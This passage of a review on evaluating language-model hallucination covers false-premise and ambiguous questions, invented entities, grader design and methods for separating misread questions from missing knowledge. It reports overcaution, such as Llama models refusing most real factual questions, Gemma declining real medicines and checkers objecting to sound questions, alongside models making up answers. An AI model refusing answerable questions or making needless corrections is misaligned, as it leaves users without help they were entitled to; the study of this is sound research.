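Specialist questions remain difficult too. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) has 350 questions on quantum computing with deliberately false premises. One false premise is that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, when in fact it solves particular problems, such as factoring whole numbers. GPT-5.2 Pro handled 65% of these questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 66%, compared with 81% and 80% on 350 ordinary open-ended questions. The two sets contain different questions, so the false premises may not account for the whole gap.

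A model that corrects a false claim in one setting may not correct it in another. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside routine writing tasks. The table shows the percentage of claims that each of four of these models corrected.

| Model | Claim alone | Claim inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96 | 10 |
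| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 68 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 99 | 80 |

The test is harsher than the table suggests. Each task came with an instruction that discouraged unrequested comments, so a model had to go against the user's wishes to correct the claim. Chen and colleagues also tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim and reported how many attempts it took before a model complied, so the second column appears to count only claims that the model corrected every time. Still, a benchmark that presents false premises only as bare questions would rate GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as almost equally reliable.

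### When models correct too much

A model could pass a test of only questions with false presuppositions by objecting to everything. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) therefore also scored responses to sound questions in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. When a question has a false presupposition, a response gets 1 for ignoring or reinforcing it and 5 for clearly identifying it and explaining why it is false. When a question is sound, a response gets 1 for wrongly trying to correct the user and 5 for not trying to.

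Across four benchmarks and several model families, methods that improved the first score usually lowered the second. Many of these methods list a question's presuppositions and check each one, and the checking was the weak step. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of true ones. On simpler questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 94% of false presuppositions and accepted 76% of true ones.

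Even with the better result, a checker would make mostly needless corrections in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from real chats and found false presuppositions in about 13. If each question had one presupposition to check, the checker would correctly reject about 12 of the 13 false ones. It would also reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two thirds of its objections would be mistaken.

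Wang and colleagues combine the two scores in the same proportions. With *V*ꜰ for the average score on faulty questions and *V*ᴛ for the average on sound ones, the expected score is

*V* = 0.13*V*ꜰ + 0.87*V*ᴛ.

When 87% of questions are sound and 13% are faulty, a method that loses one point on sound questions has to gain about 6.7 points (0.87/0.13) on faulty ones to break even. None of the methods gained that much, and simply asking the model to answer the question had the best expected score. On a benchmark with equal numbers of sound and faulty questions, a gain of one point would have been enough.

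The result depends on the 13%, a rough estimate from a sample of 100. The true rate could be from about 8% to 21%, and it probably differs between subjects. Yu and colleagues found about 25% on Reddit but fewer than 5% in Natural Questions, a widely used set of heavily filtered search queries. At 25%, a gain of three points would offset a loss of one. The formula also treats the two errors as equally harmful, although confirming a patient's mistaken belief about a treatment may do more harm than questioning a correct one.

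Evaluators also disagree about false premises that make no difference to the answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a question about the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil", along with a text that gives New York's population as 8.5 million. The expected response is 8.5 million. On the scale used by Wang and colleagues, that reply should get the lowest score because it ignores a false presupposition. A reply that gave the number and mentioned that New York is not in Brazil would serve the user better than a bare number or a refusal.

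### Questions with several readings

AmbigQA (2020) is the usual starting point for tests of ambiguity. It found that over half of the questions it took from Natural Questions had more than one plausible answer. It then rewrote each ambiguous question as several precise ones with their own answers. Some later datasets, such as ASQA, ask for a longer answer that covers the different readings. Others, such as ClariQ, pair vague requests with suitable clarifying questions.

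In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) used 1,000 AmbigQA questions to compare what models say about a question with how they respond when asked it. Of the questions, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

Most of the ten models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. They still almost always answered when given the questions themselves. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

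The study covers older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its prompt asked for an answer, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. A low rate of such questions is not necessarily a failure, because a model can instead state which reading it chose or answer all of them, and either may be quicker for the user than another exchange. Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a reply that listed all three Annies would count as an answer, as would one that picked the actress from 1982 without mentioning the others.

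### Things that do not exist

Asking a model about something that does not exist can test whether it admits ignorance. Any description it gives is made up, so scoring requires no reference answer. HalluLens has a two-part task of this kind, NonExistentRefusal. For the first part, Bang and colleagues swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce 8,000 new ones, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and checked them against databases of real names. For the second, language models invented names for 1,950 businesses, events and products, and a web search confirmed that the names were unused. The false acceptance rate is the share of these requests that a model answers as if the thing existed.

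HalluLens also has two tasks on real subjects, both built from Wikipedia. LongWiki requires answers of at least a paragraph and checks their claims against Wikipedia. PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short factual questions that an ideal model should not refuse, so it shows whether models that are cautious about invented things also refuse questions about real ones. The table gives the rates, as percentages, for five of the 13 models, all from 2024.

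| Model | Accepted mixed names | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Refused real questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11 | 2 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 7 | 83 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60 | 13 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 19 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | 78 | 8 |

The Llama models seldom accepted invented names, but they also refused most of the real questions. General caution doesn't fully explain this, because Claude 3 Sonnet refused real questions as often as the larger Llama model but accepted five times as many mixed names.

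The two tests do not match exactly, because the questions about invented things ask for a general description, while those about real things ask for one precise fact, such as who played the flute on a particular song. A model may have learned that the song exists but not who played on it. If it then declines to answer, Bang and colleagues call this a false refusal because they assume the answer was in the model's training data, but a model does not retain everything in its training data.

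A model can get better at declining to describe invented things without getting better at avoiding wrong answers to real questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open family of models, gives HalluLens results for two sizes. The smaller model declined to describe 87% of the invented businesses, events and products, up from 27% for its predecessor. But the share of real questions it answered wrongly barely changed, from 71.9% to 71.5%. For the larger model, that share rose from 54% to 60%.

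*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) extended the method to 62,411 invented terms and names, none of which appears in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted an invented term 6% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 42% of the time when asked what it meant. Asking what an invented term means presupposes that the term exists, so the question also has a false premise.

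Jung and Gonen tested the models without web search. They note that search often helps commercial chatbots recognise an invented name, because the name returns no matches. Search may help less with rare but real terms, because a model can find a few pages about them and still make things up.

### How ordinary grading treats a correction

These tests are built around faulty questions, but the designers of most benchmarks assume that their questions are sound, and their graders have no separate verdict for a justified correction. Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA's grader was inconsistent on some replies, including correct answers that also corrected an assumption in the question. In their revised prompt, they tell the grader to ignore corrections to the question unless they contradict the reference answer.

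This works as long as the reference answer is right. Suppose the benchmark had mistakenly included the question about which Dutch player opened the scoring, with "Wout Weghorst" as the reference answer. A grader following this reference should mark "Argentina scored first, and Weghorst scored the first Dutch goal" correct, since it contains the name, and "No Dutch player did" incorrect, although it is true. It would also give full credit to the bare name "Wout Weghorst", which accepts the false premise.

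HalluLens has a similar weakness. On PreciseWikiQA, an attempt to correct the question does not count as a refusal, because the questions are supposed to be valid. The grader therefore compares the attempt with the reference answer and counts a mismatch as a hallucination. Bang and colleagues found that 97.2% of a sample of their reference answers were correct. For the few per cent that are wrong, a correct response could be marked as a hallucination.

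The SimpleQA Verified prompt grades clarifying questions as "not attempted". In one of its examples, the question is about Barack Obama's children, and the model replies that it needs to know which Obama the user means. The grade seems fair here because the question gives his full name, but a necessary clarifying question would get the same grade.

The case for scoring a request for clarification as "not attempted" is that the benchmark's questions are meant to have one answer. Haas and colleagues removed the clearly ambiguous ones, so the rest usually don't need clarification. If such requests earned credit, a model could make one whenever it didn't know the answer. The test also has no user to reply, so the grader can't find out whether the model would then have answered correctly. The rule is mild, since "not attempted" does not count as a wrong answer.

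Real questions often have more than one answer, as AmbigQA shows. Even SimpleQA's checks let some of these through, including one that asked when John Lennon's Rolls-Royce went on show, though it had done so in two different years. A model that knew about both occasions and asked which one the user meant would have been graded the same as a model that knew nothing about the car. The F-score also rewards guessing which reading is meant. A model with an F-score of 50% that knew the answers to three equally likely readings would do better to choose one at random than to ask.

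The rule suits a test of how many facts a model can recall. It is misleading when developers use the same score to decide how a chatbot should respond to the public, or when readers treat the "not attempted" rate as a measure of evasiveness.

### What an evaluation has to record

An evaluation needs a record of what, if anything, is wrong with each question to tell a justified correction from an evasion. For a false premise, the record should contain the false statement and its correction, as in CREPE. For an ambiguous question, it should list the possible readings and the answer to each, as in AmbigQA. For a missing document, it should state what the model did and did not receive, and for an invented name, how the dataset's makers confirmed that the name was unused.

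The record also needs a date, because whether a question's premise is false can depend on when someone asks it. *MultiHoax* (2025) gives the example of a question about when a season of the cartoon *Steven Universe* is coming to the streaming service Hulu.

The evaluation then has to record whether the response points out the actual fault and whether its correction is true. The table records both for five replies to the question about which Dutch player opened the scoring.

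| Reply | Does it point out the fault? | Is the correction true? |
|---|---|---|
| "None did. Nahuel Molina scored first, for Argentina" | Yes | Yes |
| "None did. Lionel Messi scored first, for Argentina" | Yes | Partly: Argentina did score first, but through Molina |
| "I can't answer that" | No | No correction |
| "Virgil van Dijk was the Dutch captain" | No | No correction, though the statement is true |
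| "Wout Weghorst" | No | No correction |

If the evaluation recorded only whether the model had named a Dutch scorer, the first four replies would look the same. Jung and Gonen found replies like the second when they read 64 responses that their grader had accepted as abstentions, 11 of which contained false or invented claims. In one, Mistral 7B wrote that an invented "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that had not happened either.

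PhantomBench has no good category for true answers to a different question. If a model says it doesn't recognise a term and suggests a similar one, the reply counts as an abstention. But a model may instead explain the similar term without mentioning the switch. Asked about the invented "deathinducing excitation", for example, it might describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real. Jung and Gonen leave such replies outside their framework, but acknowledge that users are likely to overlook the substitution. To separate the two kinds of reply, an evaluation must record which term the reply explains or suggests and whether it tells the user about the switch.

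A single reply also cannot show whether a model detected the fault in a question or would have rejected any question of that kind. Google's Gemma 2 models declined to describe the invented medicines in HalluLens, but Bang and colleagues found that they declined to discuss real medicines too. An evaluation therefore needs results on similar questions that have no fault. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, reports results for both kinds of question. The model needlessly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, which on its own would have made it look close to ideal, but it made up an answer to 69% of 110 questions with false premises.

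## Can a test tell a misread question from missing knowledge?

When someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson studied this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. People who accept the question's false premise know enough to reject it. "Two" would be correct if the question named Noah, so they have in effect answered a different question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that people are particularly likely to miss such a distortion when it involves familiar cultural knowledge.

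Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark may have missed the wrong name, or may believe that Moses built the ark. A researcher can separate the two cases by also asking who built it. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) applied this idea to language models. The researchers asked questions with a hidden error and tested whether each model had the knowledge to spot it. If it didn't, they did not count its answer as an illusion. Smaller models often failed because they didn't understand the question or lacked the knowledge, but OpenAI's GPT-3-davinci-003 fell for 72% of the illusions. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) reported that such errors had disappeared in GPT-4.

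Whether a test can tell a misread question from missing knowledge also depends on how researchers code the replies. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) warned two models that some questions had something wrong with them and told them to reply "wrong" to those. One question asked in which comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat, though Snoopy is a dog. Any reply other than "wrong" counted as a missed error, so "Peanuts" and "don't know" received the same code, even though "don't know" may reflect missing knowledge.

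### Asking again in other words

Kim and colleagues use the term "semantic illusion" much more broadly, and the question doesn't have to contain a mistake like "Moses". They take a question that a model has failed to answer correctly and ask it again with different wording, a different instruction, or a different decoding setting, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If every answer is wrong and confident, they call it a confabulation and suspect that the model lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

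Write *c*₀ for the original prompt, *V* for the set of other conditions, and *r*(*c*) for the response under condition *c*. If *r*(*c*₀) is correct, there is no hallucination. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

semantic illusion: *r*(*c*) is correct for at least one *c* in *V*

expressed uncertainty: *r*(*c*) is never correct, but expresses uncertainty for at least one *c*

confabulation: *r*(*c*) is incorrect and confident for every *c*, including *c*₀.

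The table applies these rules to invented replies to the question about the Dutch goalscorer.

| Reply to the original prompt | Replies under the other conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | Anything | No hallucination |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | "Wout Weghorst" once, otherwise "Virgil van Dijk" | Semantic illusion |
| "I don't know" | "Wout Weghorst" once, otherwise "Virgil van Dijk" | Semantic illusion |
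| "Virgil van Dijk" | "I don't know" once, otherwise "Virgil van Dijk" | Expressed uncertainty |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Wrong names every time | Confabulation |

Each label applies to a question rather than a single response, so some labels conflict with Kim and colleagues' own definition of a hallucination as a confident incorrect response. A model that replies "I don't know" to the original prompt is still recorded as hallucinating if one rewording produces the right name. A model that confidently names van Dijk is not recorded as hallucinating if it expresses doubt once in response to another version of the prompt and never gets the answer right.

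The test used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and short questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Each question had 30 paraphrases, generated with AI and checked for changes of meaning and for hints. Combining these with three instructions and five decoding settings gave 450 conditions per question. A second version added a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

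Without the extra instruction, 62% of the questions that the models failed were classed as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. With it, the figures were 64%, 4% and 32%. Nearly a third of the questions stopped counting as hallucinations, although the instruction did not change the models' replies to the original prompts.

About ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels, which agreed well with those based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8). The decoding setting also made little difference to the labels. Llama's responses were worded identically across settings only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. Adding paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the knowledge.

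### What researchers define and test

Few studies of hallucination make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers about text from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. Researchers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error in 35% of the papers, any factual error in 40%, any departure from a source in 21%, and any inconsistency within a response in 4%. These categories are rough. Kim and colleagues put Bang and colleagues' HalluLens among the papers that count any factual error, although it defines hallucination by comparison with the training data and the input.

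Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 said hallucination should be kept apart from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

The audit also found that researchers rarely try rewording a question before concluding that a model needs outside knowledge or more training. Kim and colleagues report that 15% of the 91 papers reached this conclusion, and that most of those had not tested rewording. But the 15% covers only papers that had passed two earlier filters. In their full list, 48 papers (53%) reached this conclusion, and 41 of the 48 had not tested rewording. The test may not have applied to some of the 41.

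### Fourteen methods, three kinds of failure

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels. The table gives average results, as percentages, for methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of flagged errors that a method turned into right answers.

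| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, without the "I don't know" instruction | 34.2 | 35.6 | 22.9 |
| Missed, with the instruction | 50.4 | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Corrected, without the instruction | 3.9 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| Corrected, with the instruction | 2.2 | 30.4 | 0.4 |

These methods were best at flagging replies in which the model had already expressed doubt, where readers need the least help. On average, they missed half of the confabulations that remained after the model was invited to admit ignorance. Miss rates varied widely between methods, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular method. The difference in corrections is much clearer.

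Only methods that add outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%. One of the three methods in this group is CONSTRAINT SCORE, Hao and colleagues' measure of how many conditions a response meets. The group average also includes two quite different methods, so it doesn't show whether checking the conditions helps more with one kind of error than another.

Kim and colleagues take the gap in corrections as evidence that the two kinds of hallucination are distinct. But some of the gap follows from the definitions. A model has already produced the right answer to every question labelled a semantic illusion, so almost anything that changes its output has some chance of producing that answer again. A confabulation is an error that remained after every change they tried. Hiding the paraphrases from the methods doesn't remove this advantage.

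It would be fairer to compare the uncertainty-based methods with asking the question again in different words. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the reworded variants and Llama on 13%. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, so they seem to do better than a random rewording, though a median and an average are not strictly comparable.

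### Does a recovered answer reveal a misreading?

Suppose a model names Nahuel Molina as the Dutch scorer, then names Wout Weghorst when the question is reworded. It may have overlooked "Dutch" the first time, it may have understood the question both times but retrieved the right name only once, or it may have guessed. All three cases would be semantic illusions under Kim and colleagues' definition. The researchers claim only that the knowledge is accessible, and even that is too strong if the right answer was a guess.

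Guessing works surprisingly well when one success is enough. If a question asks for the month in which someone was born, a random guess is right one time in twelve. The chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (11/12)^*k*,

which is 58% for ten attempts and 93% for thirty. Real attempts are not independent, because models tend to repeat their answers, so the true figures would be lower. Names are also harder to guess than months.

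The stability of the labels is some evidence against random guessing. If models were guessing among a dozen options, many more questions would become semantic illusions between the tenth and thirtieth paraphrases. Unreliable recall fits the results better. A model that retrieves the right name a fifth of the time would retrieve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time, so further paraphrases would change few labels.

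Kim and colleagues also checked whether the paraphrases gave away the answer. They measured how much each paraphrase changed the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, and found that the changes centred on zero. This rules out a general leak, but a few helpful paraphrases could still change the label, because it depends on the most successful condition rather than the typical one.

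The test can also misclassify a misread question as missing knowledge, because a model may misread every version in the same way. If it consistently overlooks "Dutch", it will name Molina in all 450 conditions. A faulty reference answer can also make a model appear to lack knowledge, since the grader will reject the right answer however the question is worded.

### Familiar puzzles with a detail changed

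Altered puzzles give better evidence of misreading because solving them takes almost no knowledge. In the altered cowboy riddle, for example, a model only has to count the days. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain a failure on these puzzles, as with the missing articles in FaithQA.

Fascendini and colleagues tested whether memory of the original riddles was responsible. They gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the originals. Memorising a riddle multiplied a model's odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the altered version by 0.76. A model with an otherwise even chance on both versions would then have a 59% chance on the original and a 43% chance on the altered one.

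The effect is modest, but it is hard to explain as missing knowledge or random error, because neither would make models worse specifically on riddles whose originals they remember. Misreading the question would explain this, and also why most of the wrong answers included a needless trick.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models of the time were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions, often repeating the solution to the original. Some wrong answers could still have come from poor reasoning about a correctly understood puzzle, so the researchers classified individual steps in samples of the models' reasoning. A step that distorts the puzzle's clues points to a misreading, while a wrong conclusion from accurately stated clues points to faulty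 logic. An automatic version of this classification matched human annotators only 71% of the time, so it is better suited to finding examples of these errors than to counting them.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows it replacing the question with a different one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changed a well-known puzzle in which a breeding pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. The new version makes the rabbits permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. A model without extended reasoning gave this answer. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. It had read the condition and replaced it. A test based only on final answers could not distinguish this from overlooking the condition. Written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model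 reaches its answer, but in this case the assumption of temporary infertility also explains the result.

Another approach is to keep the logic of an altered puzzle and change its setting. If a model fails a simplified river-crossing puzzle but solves the same problem in another setting, its memory of the famous puzzle is a likely cause. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes how to make such pairs from 64 simplified puzzles with short answers. A strong model rewrites each puzzle in new wording, and the researchers check that the logic and the answer are unchanged. They also ask the same model to solve the new version, and discard the version if the model fails. That model is therefore guaranteed to succeed on the new puzzles, so its success is not evidence about what caused the original error. The pairs are more informative for other models, although the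 selection may still favour easier wording.

### What further evidence would separate the causes?

The same methods could work for factual questions. The table shows what each explanation predicts if a model answers the football question with "Nahuel Molina".

| Test | The model ignored "Dutch" | It recalls the scorer unreliably | It is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask many times and compare the wrong answers | They mostly name Argentine scorers | They vary, but the right name keeps returning | They vary, and the right name is no more common than chance predicts |
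| Replace "Dutch" with "Argentine" | The answer stays the same | The answer usually changes | Any change is unrelated to the new condition |
| Compare a wording that emphasises "Dutch" with one that changes the question as much but does not | Emphasis helps more | Both help about equally | Neither helps beyond chance |
| Ask separately for Molina's nationality and for the scorers by team | The answers are right | The answer about scorers varies | The answers are often wrong |

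No single row can settle whether a model misread the question or lacked the knowledge. A model that wrongly treats Molina as Dutch would also name him repeatedly, and only the separate question about his nationality would reveal the error. A model can also give a fact correctly when asked directly but fail to use it in a longer question, which would be neither missing knowledge nor, strictly, a misreading.

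Repeating the original wording is a useful control for all these tests. If a model recovers the right answer just as often when it is asked the same question again, the rewording did not cause the recovery. Kim and colleagues' label combines changes of wording, instruction and decoding, so it cannot separate their effects. It would help to report the share of correct answers for each kind of change, and to require more correct answers than guessing would likely produce.

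### Answers that change from day to day

Chatbot users also see answers change when the question stays the same. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers responses to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the responses by hand. The five chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

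Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old information as current, and a few answers were clearly inconsistent. Full Fact counts an answer as consistent if it stays materially the same over time and when the question is reworded. To find the cause of an error, it is better to treat these two conditions separately, because only rewording changes what the model has to read.

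If a model answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, we can conclude that it had the knowledge all along only if nothing else changed. The company may have updated the model overnight, or the chatbot may have found a new web page. New pages matter especially for claims in the news. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked models about false claims before and after publishing articles about them, and received misinformation at both stages. Asking a fixed version of each model the same questions every day, with search turned off, would show how much its answers vary without new information.

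Several models also gave a single answer to questions on which the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. An answer that is true only of England is no use to someone in Scotland. This error could have at least two causes: the model may lack knowledge of the Scottish rule, or it may have that knowledge but fail to account for where the user lives. Asking directly about Scotland would distinguish these two causes.

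### Detectors that recognise the question

Some researchers try to detect missing knowledge from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They train a small program, called a predictor, to use this activity to forecast whether the answer will be wrong. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue that a successful predictor has often just learned to recognise difficult questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

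Three cues can help a predictor flag hallucinations without revealing whether the model knows the particular fact. One is the topic: if a model is good at science and bad at history, a predictor can do well by flagging every history question. Another is the format, since a random guess has at least an even chance of being right on a question with two options but almost none on an open one. The third is a faulty question. If a dataset asks for Daniel Bernoulli's field and accepts only "physics", other correct answers count as hallucinations, and the predictor can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

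Seo and colleagues propose a measure called the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE, which estimates how well a predictor could do using only information about the question. They subtract it from the predictor's actual performance:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ performance with all information − AQE.

Suppose a predictor ranks a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 80% of the time, and would do so 70% of the time using the question alone. Only the remaining 10 percentage points would reflect information about the model. This subtraction is approximate because the two sources can overlap. A model's uncertainty about history, for example, may be a real sign of ignorance and also be predictable from the topic. Subtracting would then count it as information about the question.

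Seo and colleagues found that existing methods rely heavily on cues in the question, and that predictors that do this generalise poorly to other data. They also criticise SelfAware, a dataset meant to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge. It labels questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model, so a system can get the label right by understanding the question, regardless of what the model knows.

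The same problem could affect one of Kim and colleagues' results. They found that methods which read a model's internal activity detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions. These methods also detected confabulations better than methods based on the wording or consistency of the model's answers did. But the questions come from two sources, one of which, SimpleQA, contains questions selected for difficulty. If confabulations are more common among the SimpleQA questions, a detector could find many of them by responding to the kind of question. Comparing confabulations and semantic illusions from the same source, on the same topic and with the same type of answer, would test this.
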